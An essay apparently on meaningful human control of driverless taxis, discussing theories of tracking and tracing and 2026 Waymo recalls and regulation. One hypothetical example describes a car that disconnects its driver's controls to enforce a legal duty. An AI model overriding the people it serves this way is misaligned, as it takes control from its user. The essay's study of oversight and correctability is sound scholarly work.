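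The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together, the two groups have the required understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person has all of it. A taxi company could have the same gap if its engineers knew that the software had trouble with tricycles but left the choice of streets to managers who didn't know about the problem.

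Tracing is partly a way to find someone to blame after a crash, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put more weight on preventing crashes. A person who knows about the taxi's trouble with tricycles, and that they will have to answer for it, has the information and the motive to keep the taxi off certain streets until the engineers fix the problem.

### The taxi behind the cyclist

The taxi waiting behind the cyclist has at least three reasons to respond to: the late passenger's wish to get past, the cyclist's safety, and the legislators' aim of keeping vehicles out of the path of oncoming traffic.

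Watching the taxi wait doesn't show whether it tracks any of these reasons. It may be waiting because the lane is too narrow to pass safely, because it has classified the cyclist as a slow car, or because a rule forbids it from ever touching a solid line. It would behave the same way here in all three cases, so to tell them apart we have to ask what it would do if the reasons were different.

| What changes | What a taxi that tracks the reasons would do |
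|---|---|
| The cyclist stops at the kerb and waves it past | Pass, if the lane leaves enough room |
| The cyclist starts to wobble | Drop further back |
| The passenger is no longer in a hurry | Wait more readily where passing would be safe and legal |
| The passenger is seriously ill | Treat delay as more costly, but still not endanger the cyclist |
| The legislature permits crossing the line to pass slow cyclists | Cross when the oncoming lane is clear |

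The taxi can use its own sensors to respond to the wobble within a second, but it can't respond to a new law until somebody at the company reads the law, changes the software, tests it and sends it to the vehicles. If this takes a month, the taxi fails to track the legislators' reasons for a month, however good its sensors are. Tracking is therefore a property of the company and its vehicles together.

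Road design can also contribute to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it separate lanes, so that it never met any. The company would then satisfy the cyclist's reasons by restricting where the taxi drives.

The passenger is a poor candidate for tracing. She doesn't know how the taxi detects bicycles or how much room it leaves them, and she can't easily find out. The legislators understand the solid line but probably not the software. A safety manager at the company might qualify, even without knowing that this particular cyclist existed, if she knew how the taxi behaves around cyclists and solid lines, knew in which conditions it handles them badly, and accepted that an injured cyclist could fairly demand an explanation from her.

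### When the reasons conflict

The taxi can't always satisfy everyone. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put almost exactly this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and six from industry, all but one based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. In a video, an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double solid lines forbid crossing and no safe passing zone is in view, but the opposite lane is empty.

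The questionnaire set out three things that the car could do and explained that each one neglected somebody.

| What the car does | Passenger's wish to be on time | Cyclist's wish for a safe distance | Policymaker's wish for vehicles to keep to their lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays behind | Neglected | Respected | Respected |
| Overtakes within its own lane | Respected | Neglected | Respected |
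| Overtakes in the opposite lane | Respected | Respected | Neglected |

The published results cover the experts' open answers. The researchers asked what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, then what would happen next in the video and why. They sorted the answers to the first question into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, obedience to the law, efficiency, fairness, comfort and care for the environment. Each author coded the interviews separately, then they settled their disagreements together.

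Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, such as saving time and sparing the people behind from frustration. Some also said what the car should do. Only one, the sole expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said it should stay behind. Several others thought it should overtake even though this might break the law. Some pointed out that a car following close behind may be stressful for a cyclist, so waiting may not respect the cyclist's reasons as fully as the table suggests.

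Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would get in the way of legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the vehicle should act pragmatically, provided this is fully safe. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs a justification and limits.

By contrast, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested in 2018 that an automated car should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules set by public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions as well. By that standard the taxi is right to wait, though by the experts' standard it might be wrong. Both sides accept the tracking condition but disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected such disagreements, because calling a reason relevant is already a moral judgement. The condition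 requires the taxi to respond to the right reasons, but engineers can't use it to work out which reasons those are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later tried to make the choice of reasons less arbitrary with a "proximity scale", which orders reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour.

Sometimes the law resolves the conflict. One of the experts said that in Britain a driver may legally overtake a cyclist riding at less than 10 mph. The cyclist in front of the taxi is riding at about 7.5 mph, so under that rule the taxi could cross the line without neglecting anybody's reasons. The exception also shows why tracking a rule differs from tracking the reason for it. If the line exists to prevent head-on collisions, the taxi has little reason to wait when the road ahead is visibly empty for a long way, although legislators may also want to keep drivers from making that judgement themselves.

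The study is weaker evidence about driverless taxis than about cars with a driver. Five of the experts assumed that a person in the car could take over and overtake manually, which a passenger in a taxi with no steering wheel can't do. Suryana and colleagues also recruited experts partly through their own professional contacts. They sorted the answers using categories taken from the theory of meaningful human control, so the interviews could not show whether that theory is right. The interviews do show that people who know these vehicles well give conflicting reasons for an ordinary manoeuvre, and that the same reason can support opposite actions. For example, safety was one expert's reason to stay behind and another's reason to overtake.

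### Control over a long delay

An engineer may make a decision about cyclists months before the taxi encounters one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that nobody on Earth could steer in time to avoid a crater. This example helps to show whether such a delay matters.

Suppose the engineers want the vehicle to avoid steep slopes, and geologists want it to approach a certain kind of rock. The team builds and programs it accordingly. When a crater comes into view, the vehicle turns aside long before anyone on Earth has seen the crater. If the geologists had cared more about craters than about keeping the vehicle intact, the team would have programmed it differently and it would have driven to the edge. Its behaviour therefore depends on the team's reasons, as tracking requires. If somebody on the team understands what the vehicle can do and accepts responsibility if it is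 lost, the tracing condition is also met.

Nobody on Earth has operational control at the crater, yet this relation between the team's reasons and the vehicle's movements still holds. The Uber operator in Arizona, by contrast, sat within reach of the brake, but her vehicle failed to respond to the strongest reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a person can have control in the morally relevant sense without being close to the event in space or time, or being its most immediate cause.

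Delay can still make the vehicle act on an outdated reason. If the geologists change their minds while it is approaching the crater, their new reason will reach it too late. The longer the delay, the more the team must anticipate. Mars is also an easy case, because the people whose reasons count all belong to one project and there are no bystanders. The taxi has to respond to strangers who had no part in designing it and who may want incompatible things.

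### The machine as part of a person's decision

The argument depends mostly on treating the machine as part of somebody's own decision-making mechanism. If the taxi is merely an object that engineers made and released, its response to the cyclist is not the engineers' response, and it is unclear why its good behaviour should count as their control.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports part of the argument. Under their theory, people can be responsible for something they had no power to change at the time, and they can be responsible for omissions and consequences as well as actions. If an engineer releases taxi software that she knows is dangerous around bicycles, an injured cyclist can hold her responsible because the decision was her own and she could respond to reasons when she made it. She can be responsible without the taxi being part of her mind, just as an owner who neglects a truck's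 brakes can be responsible when it rolls down a hill.

But this gives the engineer guidance control over the release of the software, which doesn't imply that she guides the taxi when it slows down behind a cyclist she doesn't know is there. The man with the notebook reads it himself and acts on what he reads, whereas the engineer consults nothing when the taxi meets the cyclist. She may be asleep while a thousand copies of her software respond to different streets.

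The theory also concerns a single person who both responds to reasons and owns the response. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow these roles to separate. Their taxi may track the reasons of legislators or designers, as long as those reasons are human, while a safety manager with different concerns satisfies the tracing condition. The system then contains each part of guidance control, but no individual has guidance control as Fischer and Ravizza define it.

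The tracing condition also weakens the ownership requirement. For Fischer and Ravizza, people must see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. The tracing condition only requires that they be in a position to see this. A manager who has never thought about it might therefore qualify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more than their definition requires. In discussing weapons, they say a system may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, regardless of how regulations assign responsibility.

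None of this refutes them, because they do not claim to have deduced their conditions from Fischer and Ravizza. They call guidance control a promising starting point "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility", and they extend it to machines conditionally, saying that if we consider autonomous systems part of the mechanisms through which people act, then conditions like these may be the right ones. The argument therefore has to be judged by whether it is reasonable to see machines this way.

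The view that people can control a machine without operating it is most reasonable for general policies. A company that decides how much room its taxis will leave for cyclists, tests whether they do so, and changes the software when they don't is guiding how the taxis treat cyclists, much as a bank guides its lending through the rules it gives its branches. The policy responds to reasons because people at the company do. The view is less convincing for a particular manoeuvre in circumstances nobody at the company considered. The taxi may still do what a thoughtful person would want, but it is harder to say that a person guided it, and critics doubt that a match between a machine's behaviour and human reasons is control at all.

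### Control for bad ends

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad ends. In their example, a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that gives her a military advantage. They argue that both conditions hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, though they are bad, and its behaviour traces back to a person who understood what she was doing. She is clearly to blame, so there is no responsibility gap.

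Similarly, suppose a taxi company's managers work out that passing cyclists closely saves 20 seconds a trip, and they program the taxis to do so, knowing that some cyclists will be hurt. On this account, the taxis may be under the managers' meaningful human control, and the injured cyclists would know whom to accuse.

The concession is sensible, since people are often in control when they do wrong. But it is hard to reconcile with the official definition, which requires a system to respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The cyclist's safety is surely one of these reasons, and the managers' taxis ignore it. The taxis meet the definition only if the managers' wish to save time counts as the relevant reason just because they deploy the taxis. "Relevant" would then mean "belonging to whoever is in charge", but in the dispute about the solid line it meant "deserving to count".

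Who has moral control depends on which of the two meanings is used. The close-passing taxis are under moral control if a machine only has to carry out the purposes of an identifiable person, but not if it has to respond to the reasons of everyone it may harm. Under the second meaning, the taxis are outside moral control even though their managers understand them thoroughly and deserve all the blame.

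## Is this control, or only good behaviour by the machine?

Suppose a man turns his music down whenever the family next door puts their baby to bed. He turns it up when they go away, and he would switch it off if one of them fell ill. His playing responds very reliably to the family's reasons, but he is just being considerate, and they don't control it. A sceptic can say the same about a good driverless taxi. It may behave well, doing everything that people have reason to want, without being under anyone's control.

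The origin of the tracking condition makes the objection harder to dismiss. Nozick used tracking to explain knowledge. If a machine's states depend in the right way on people's reasons, the machine carries good information about those reasons. Having that information is different from being under those people's control. For example, a pickpocket pays close attention to what people intend to do but is not controlled by them.

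### Two identical taxis

This thought experiment compares two driverless taxis with the same parts and software. Both wait behind the cyclist at the solid line and drop back if the cyclist wobbles. The company that made the first, the maintained taxi, is still in business, and its engineers can inspect the taxi's records, correct its software and withdraw it from the road. The company that made the second, the orphaned taxi, went bankrupt, and its staff destroyed the only means of access to the software. The orphaned taxi still picks up passengers and pays for electricity and repairs out of their fares. In reality the police could tow it away, but the thought experiment assumes that nobody has the authority or the means to do so.

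A passenger could ride in both taxis every day without noticing a difference. The tracking condition does separate them, and the sceptic has underestimated it, because it covers what the taxis would do if the world or people's reasons were different, as well as what they actually do. The orphaned taxi does well when the world changes, because its sensors work, but badly when people's reasons change. If the legislature permits drivers to cross the line, the maintained taxi can get new software, while the orphaned taxi will go on waiting behind slow cyclists for as long as it runs.

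However, it separates them only because the orphaned taxi's software never changes. Suppose instead that the software infers what people have reason to want from what they say and write, and changes the taxi's driving to match. If legislators came to think that crossing the line was safer for cyclists, the taxi would begin to cross. Both taxis would then respond to changes in people's reasons, but still nobody could tell the orphaned taxi what to do. If the city asked it to avoid a street, the software would treat the request as evidence of the city's reasons, and the taxi would stay away only if the software gave those reasons enough weight. The city would be in the same position as the family with the considerate neighbour.

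A defender of tracking could answer that people also have reason to want a machine to follow their instructions, so a taxi that can ignore the city doesn't fully track their reasons. This is a fair answer, but a defender who gives it accepts most of the sceptic's case, namely that responding to people's interests is not enough and that somebody must have authority over the taxi.

### What tracing adds

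Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing. They argue that a system that fails this requirement is not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it is, and compare it to a brainwashed person.

The orphaned taxi fails the tracing condition only if there is no suitable person in its past. Suppose the bankrupt company had a safety manager who understood the taxi thoroughly, approved its release, and knows that an injured cyclist may fairly blame her. The definition requires one such person in the system's design history or present use. She qualifies, although she has retired and cannot now make the taxi sound its horn, so both taxis satisfy the condition.

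This is because, under tracing, the drunk driver is responsible for the crash even though she had already lost control when it happened. Meeting the tracing condition therefore doesn't prove that she was in control of the car at the time.

In their commentary, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set stricter requirements for tracing than they do in their definition. They write that it requires people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes". The retired manager may be motivated, but she isn't capable. They also say that whether someone is in control of an outcome depends partly on that person's position in a recognised system of duties, and she lost her position when the company closed. Either requirement would distinguish the two taxis, but the definition includes only what the person understands or could understand. It therefore needs an addition, which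 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably accept.

### Whose reasons does a machine track?

Tracking would look more like control if it at least showed who was in control. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that it can't do this on one large family of moral theories. He first distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which are whatever moves a person to do it. On one influential view, a motivating reason is a belief together with a desire.

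A person's motivating reasons can differ from the normative reasons. Suppose a manager programs taxis to pass cyclists at half a metre because she wants to please them and believes that they like company. She has a motivating reason for the rule, but there is no normative reason for it, because her belief is false. Another manager might have the facts right, knowing that close passing frightens cyclists, but fail to see that this is a reason against it. In both cases, a taxi that tracked the manager's motivating reasons would drive badly.

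Veluwenkamp finds that people who apply the theory tend to describe tracking in terms of motivating reasons or something close to them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, put intentions and plans on their proximity scale, and Calvert and colleagues in 2018 counted as a reason any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theory comes from Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction is not in control. The addict responds to motivating reasons, namely a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, but cannot respond to normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping. An account of machines that relies on this theory for its plausibility must therefore be about normative reasons.

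Philosophers known as reason internalists would object, because they think that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp answers in a footnote that many of them mean the motivations people would have under ideal conditions, so it would still be wrong for a machine to track people's actual motivations. Other internalists accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to be moral. In reply to them, he claims only to have shown that the theory of meaningful human control makes an assumption about reasons.

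If he is right, taxis that pass cyclists closely to save 20 seconds a trip fail the tracking condition, even if they do exactly what their managers want. The weapon in the deliberate unlawful attack also fails it, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven counted that weapon as under control. His view removes the ambiguity in the word "relevant", but it also implies that a commander who gets exactly the attack she wants lacks meaningful control of her weapon, which is odd.

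The second half of the paper is an argument with three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

Therefore, the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

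A reason is agent-neutral if it is a reason for everybody, and agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could produce as much has the same reason. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise happiness, treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral.

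To support the first premise, Veluwenkamp imagines a definition that counts a weapon as under control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. The aim is admirable, but when somebody dies unjustly, the definition gives no way to tell who must answer for it. For the second premise, he quotes supporters of the theory such as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine which people control it, and to what extent.

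The cyclist's case illustrates the third premise clearly. On a utilitarian view, the cyclist's safety gives the engineer, the manager, the passenger and the legislator equal reason to want the taxi to slow down. When the taxi slows down, it responds to a reason that all of them share, so its response does not single out any of them as the person in control. This part of the argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because someone who also believes in agent-relative reasons can still think that the safety of a stranger on the road is a reason for everybody. So for safety, the reason that matters most in traffic, tracking may not identify any particular person as the one in control.

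Veluwenkamp proposes three solutions. The first is to deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would make a set of engineering requirements depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics. The second is to let machines track motivating reasons after all, which always belong to somebody because they are states of a particular mind. However, the theory could then no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza for its justification. The third, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would identify the people who are in control and responsible.

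This last option fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of tracking, which requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. It would be harder for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio to accept, since they use the proximity scale to find out who is in control. It also doesn't answer the sceptic's objection, because tracking openly becomes a standard of good behaviour. Only tracing is then left to establish control, and the orphaned taxi can satisfy that condition.

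### Direct and indirect control

The retired manager once had some control over the orphaned taxi. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), which develops an argument they first published in 2023, calls this kind of control indirect. A person who lacks direct control over something when it happens may still have indirect control over it, because they could have prevented it earlier. This distinction differs from Firlej and Taeihagh's, which concerned dependence on an operator and trust in performance.

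Veluwenkamp and Hindriks divide the people around a machine into operators, who contribute directly to what it does, and enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make its actions possible. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. If a driverless car injures someone because its engineers were negligent, nobody is directly to blame, but the engineers are indirectly to blame. They can be to blame without having been near the collision, as can a saboteur who tampers with another person's brakes.

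They conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist. By their definition, there is a responsibility gap only if a machine has done something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can't be a reason to do what is impossible, so the two conditions contradict each other. When both seem to be met, either the event was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or people have overlooked an enabler.

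The contradiction depends on the words "blame is fitting". The concept is coherent if a responsibility gap is simply a case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, though Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that some of these cases are mere accidents and not a moral problem. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp still considers the existing concept defective and proposes dividing it into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The first name recalls a distinction in his 2022 paper between whether anyone is responsible for a harm and whether other people can find out who it is.

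This work's attention to timing is useful for comparing the two taxis. Until release, both companies had the same indirect control over how their taxis would treat cyclists. Now only the company that maintains its taxi has any. If a new kind of bicycle appears next year and the taxis' sensors miss it, that company can prevent collisions and is to blame if it doesn't try. The retired manager may deserve blame for releasing a machine that nobody could correct, but she can do nothing to prevent the collisions.

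### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real danger is a control gap. In general, a control gap exists when nobody has the control over a machine that somebody ought to have, but they define it as a shortfall in the machine itself. They use "moral control" for an agent's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A taxi presumably lacks this ability, but its makers can build it to "emulate" the ability by acting as if it responded to moral reasons. For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a control gap exists when an agent's actual causal control is less than the moral control it should have or emulate. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the term differently, for cases like the Florida crash, in which the driver had stopped carrying out his general intention to arrive safely and the car could not carry it out for him.

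How much control a machine should emulate depends on risk. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a machine has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Even a taxi that has never hit anyone may have a latent gap. In 2024, two critics, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, took this to imply that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human but need not forgive similar flaws in a machine that could have been built without them.

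When they leave the factory, the two taxis emulate moral control equally well, so by this definition either both have a control gap or neither does. They differ in whether anyone can fulfil what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the duty of moral control, which is the enablers' duty to avoid control gaps and close any that appear. As roads, laws and bicycles change, gaps will open in both taxis, and nobody can close those in the orphaned one. Its future risk may therefore be unacceptable even if it drives excellently now.

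Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap. In the case of the taxi behind the cyclist, these differ considerably in whether they give any person control.

| Way to close the gap | What it could mean for the taxi | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Make the machine a moral agent | The taxi understands why the cyclist's life matters and can itself deserve blame | The taxi |
| Provide meaningful human control | An operator understands what the taxi is doing and can improve its decision | The operator |
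| Engineer for safety | The taxi has a lower top speed and a softer front | Nobody, but the taxi needs less control |
| Use social control | The city bans the taxi from streets without a cycle lane | The city, over where the taxi drives |

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks recommend meaningful human control mainly for machines that still rely on operators, which is narrower than the Delft group's use of the term. A taxi with no operator would have to rely on the other three methods. The first is speculative and would give moral control to the machine. Safety engineering can make a machine, such as a slow foam delivery robot, harmless enough that nobody minds the lack of control, but it doesn't put anyone in control. A city can do everything they ask by making the risk acceptable and still not answer the sceptic's question.

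### Delegation and loose reins

People often get control of a task by giving it to someone else. A person who cannot fix a leaking pipe has more control over the state of the kitchen after calling a plumber, although the plumber does all the work. Ezio di Nucci, in *The Control Paradox* (2020), observes that people fear losing control to software and robots even though the aim of introducing them is often to improve control over a task. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, connect this with a broader paradox, in which technology gives humanity more power over its surroundings but also creates risks that people can hardly control.

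Di Nucci draws a comparison with politics, where citizens delegate power to representatives and may come to feel powerless as a result. He treats delegating control, ceding it and losing it as separate topics. On the ordinary meaning of the words, someone who delegates a task can take it back, while someone who cedes it can't. The company that maintains its taxi has therefore delegated the driving, but the bankrupt company has ceded it, however good the software is.

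Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, also treat the use of AI as delegation. They ask whether people can understand and challenge the decisions a public authority's AI systems make, and whether the authority can reverse the delegation. These questions distinguish the taxis better than tracking does. Outsiders might understand the orphaned taxi by studying how it drives, but nobody could reverse the decision to let it drive or receive a cyclist's complaint about it.

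Delegation also helps with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's worry that Michon's scheme counts people as in control "even when they are holding very loose reins". The worry applies to their own theory too, since they allow legislators and whole societies to control a vehicle through norms more general than any passenger's plan.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's best answer is that better automation can connect a car's behaviour more closely to its driver's reasons. The Tesla in Florida responded well to its pedals and steering wheel, but poorly to its driver's wish to get home alive. A car that had detected the truck, or had pulled over when its driver ignored the warnings, would have respected more of his reasons with less help from him. They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control.

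They illustrate this with a story about John, whose car is driving him home after a long day when it comes to the scene of an accident. He knows he ought to help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the controls, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. In their terms, the car has put a distal reason of society, the legal duty to rescue people, ahead of John's own intentions and plans. They do not campaign for cars that behave this way.

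John has lost control of his car, and a sceptic would say that the machine has it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio can answer that the lawmakers are in control, because the car enforces their rule. This is convincing if the lawmakers can repeal the rule and have the manufacturer change its cars. If no one could change them, both John and the lawmakers would depend on the machine behaving well. A rider with loose reins can shorten them when the horse heads for a ditch, but nobody can correct the orphaned taxi in this way.

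### Machines as supervised partners

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of somebody's own decision-making. This makes authority over the machine easy to overlook, because people don't normally need authority over their own minds. Sven Nyholm suggested a different view in 2018. As Veluwenkamp summarises it, people supervise autonomous systems, and philosophers should use theories about how agents act together to understand the relationship.

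On this view, a taxi company and its taxi carry passengers jointly, with the company in charge. The taxi would have to be an agent, but not necessarily a moral one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a "minimal agent", which has states like beliefs and intentions and can decide and act on its own, but can't respond to moral considerations. They suggest that young children are often a better comparison for such machines than adults. A parent crossing the road with a small child doesn't move the child's legs, and the child is not part of the parent's mind. The parent still has control because they can call the child back, and other people would blame them for failing to do so.

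Nyholm's account gives the right result for the two taxis without any further condition, since the maintained taxi has a supervisor and the orphaned one doesn't. It also doesn't require the claim that a sleeping engineer guides a taxi on a street she has never seen. But the word "partner" fits poorly. When two people carry a table together, each knows what the other is trying to do and adjusts to it, and either can reproach the other for letting go. A taxi company may have a thousand taxis and no idea what most of them are doing, and it would be pointless to reproach a taxi. The relationship is more like that between a manager and the staff of a distant branch, except that the taxis cannot be responsible for anything.

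A defender can drop the claim of partnership and keep the claim of supervision, but must then show that the supervisor is able to supervise. The Uber operator in Arizona was supposed to supervise, but the system alerted her too late to act. A company that supervises taxis as a group has more time. It can study their records over weeks and correct a pattern of close passing before anyone is hurt, but it cannot supervise what one taxi does in the next two seconds behind a particular cyclist.

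### The power to change the machine

Tracking counts as control only if somebody has both the power and the recognised right to inspect the machine, correct it and withdraw it. A hacker who broke into the orphaned taxi would have the power but not the right, while a regulator with a court order but no way to stop the taxi would lack the power. Each would only partly restore moral control.

This addition may seem to bring back regulative control, which Fischer and Ravizza did not require, because the power to correct a taxi is a power to change the outcome. The learner driver in their example turns the wheel herself, so the turn is clearly her own action, but when a machine makes the turn, something has to explain why it is anybody's action. The company's continuing power to revise the machine's behaviour is one explanation, since a company that knows how its taxis pass cyclists and does not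 change this has in effect decided that they should pass that way. The company needs this power only over the taxi's general conduct, not over every manoeuvre, so it needs much less power than a driver has.

A harder objection is that people sometimes control things they cannot correct. A skilled archer controls where her arrow lands, though she can't redirect it in flight. Perhaps the bankrupt company controlled its taxi in the same way, by designing it well, and for the first few minutes after release this seems right. But an arrow flies for a few seconds towards a target the archer can see, while a taxi may drive for ten years among people its makers never considered. The longer it drives, the less its behaviour can depend on how well they designed it. The need to be able to correct a machine therefore grows with the time it spends on its own and the variety of what it meets.

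The power to change a machine also does little good if nobody uses it. Suppose the maintained taxi's company never reads the records and ignores letters from cyclists. Its taxi then differs from the orphaned one only in what the company could do. That difference does little for an injured cyclist, although it does mean there is someone to blame. The close-passing managers have enough power but use it badly. So this power cannot replace tracking, and the company must use it in response to the reasons of the people the taxi affects.

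It also matters who in the company understands the machine and who can stop it. If an engineer knows that the taxis misjudge tricycles and would feel responsible for an injury, but only a director who has never heard of the problem can take the taxis off the street, the engineer satisfies the tracing condition but the taxis keep driving. Either she must have the authority to stop them, or the director must be obliged to listen when she asks.

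## Who makes the decisions when nobody drives?

Philosophers have tried to work out who could have moral control of a driverless taxi by asking whose reasons it responds to. Since 2023, recalls, investigations and company letters to a US senator have revealed a lot about who makes which decisions in practice.

### The proximity scale

The proximity scale of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio orders human reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. It comes from the philosophy of action, in which one movement can have several correct explanations. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present moment "proximal" and those for the distant future "distal", and Michael Bratman argued that distal intentions typically belong to larger plans. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons,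 since they coordinate people's intentions much as plans do. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio put all of these on one scale and apply it to machines.

| Kind of reason | Example on the road | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | To brake now | A driver |
| Plan | To reach the station by nine | A driver or passenger |
| Norm | To keep out of the oncoming lane | A government |
| Value | To protect people's lives | A society |

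A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. The plan to reach the station comes before the intention to brake at a particular junction and consists of many such intentions. More complex reasons affect the vehicle only through simpler ones. The scale is continuous, so the four kinds of reasons are convenient divisions of it, and only the order of the reasons matters.

Engineers could use this order to settle conflicts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give an example with two rules, for a machine with a better grasp of human reasons than any machine has now:

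1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that rule 1 allows.

In one of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's examples, Lucy distrusts automation and drives home manually in thick fog. Her car lets her steer until it detects a wreck in her lane, then swerves around it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicted with her plan to get home safely, so the car followed the plan. Under the same rules, the taxi behind the cyclist would wait, because the passenger's plan to be on time conflicts with the legislature's norm about the solid line. They present this as only one possible policy. Another might give more weight to proximal reasons and so leave users with more control.

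The scale measures distance, which is a poor indicator of importance. The two rules would let a minor traffic regulation override a passenger's plan to reach a hospital. They also provide no way to resolve a conflict between two norms.

It is also unclear where an engineer belongs on the scale. Nobody in a driverless taxi intends to brake at the moment it brakes, but an engineer decided months ago how hard it should brake for a bicycle. Her decision was made well in advance, like a law, but is as detailed as a driver's intention, so her place on the scale depends on whether we measure by time or by complexity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a delay does not change the order of the reasons, as in their example of the vehicle on Mars. If so, the engineer takes the driver's former place at the near end of the scale.

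### The designer

Calvert and colleagues also assign the driver's role to the designer. Before analysing the Florida and Arizona crashes, they set out who, in theory, has control at each level of automation.

| Level of automation | Who has operational control | Who monitors | Who could have meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Low (1 to 3) | System, with the driver | Driver | Driver and designer of the system |
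| High (4 and 5) | System | System | Designer of the system |

They warn that the list is illustrative and leaves some people out. A vehicle under meaningful human control also responds to society's reasons, conveyed through roads, signs and regulations. The table is also imprecise about level 3, where it assigns monitoring to the driver but SAE's scale assigns it to the system.

Calvert and colleagues added that vehicles which never need a human driver did not yet exist on roads, or even in most field trials. This is still true of level 5, but no longer of level 4. Waymo's driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles when the company recalled all of them in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

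With services like this running, "designer" looks like too narrow an answer. Someone must also decide which streets the vehicles use, in what weather they drive, how many people stand by to help them, and when to take them off the road. Software designers may have no say in these decisions about running a fleet.

### Setting the limits

Waymo designs its driving software, owns its vehicles and runs the service, so one company makes nearly every decision except the destination, which the passenger chooses. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Public authorities can tighten the limits within which the company makes its decisions.

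The operational design domain is mainly Waymo's choice, and the company can change it faster than it can repair the software. In spring 2026 Waymo found that its vehicles might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While it developed a remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All the affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. When the software also proved capable of driving vehicles into closed construction zones on freeways and continuing at speed, Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers worked on a fix.

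Both Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take Waymo's vehicles off the state's freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Later, three of its taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too, although the DMV has no authority there. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its vehicles can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

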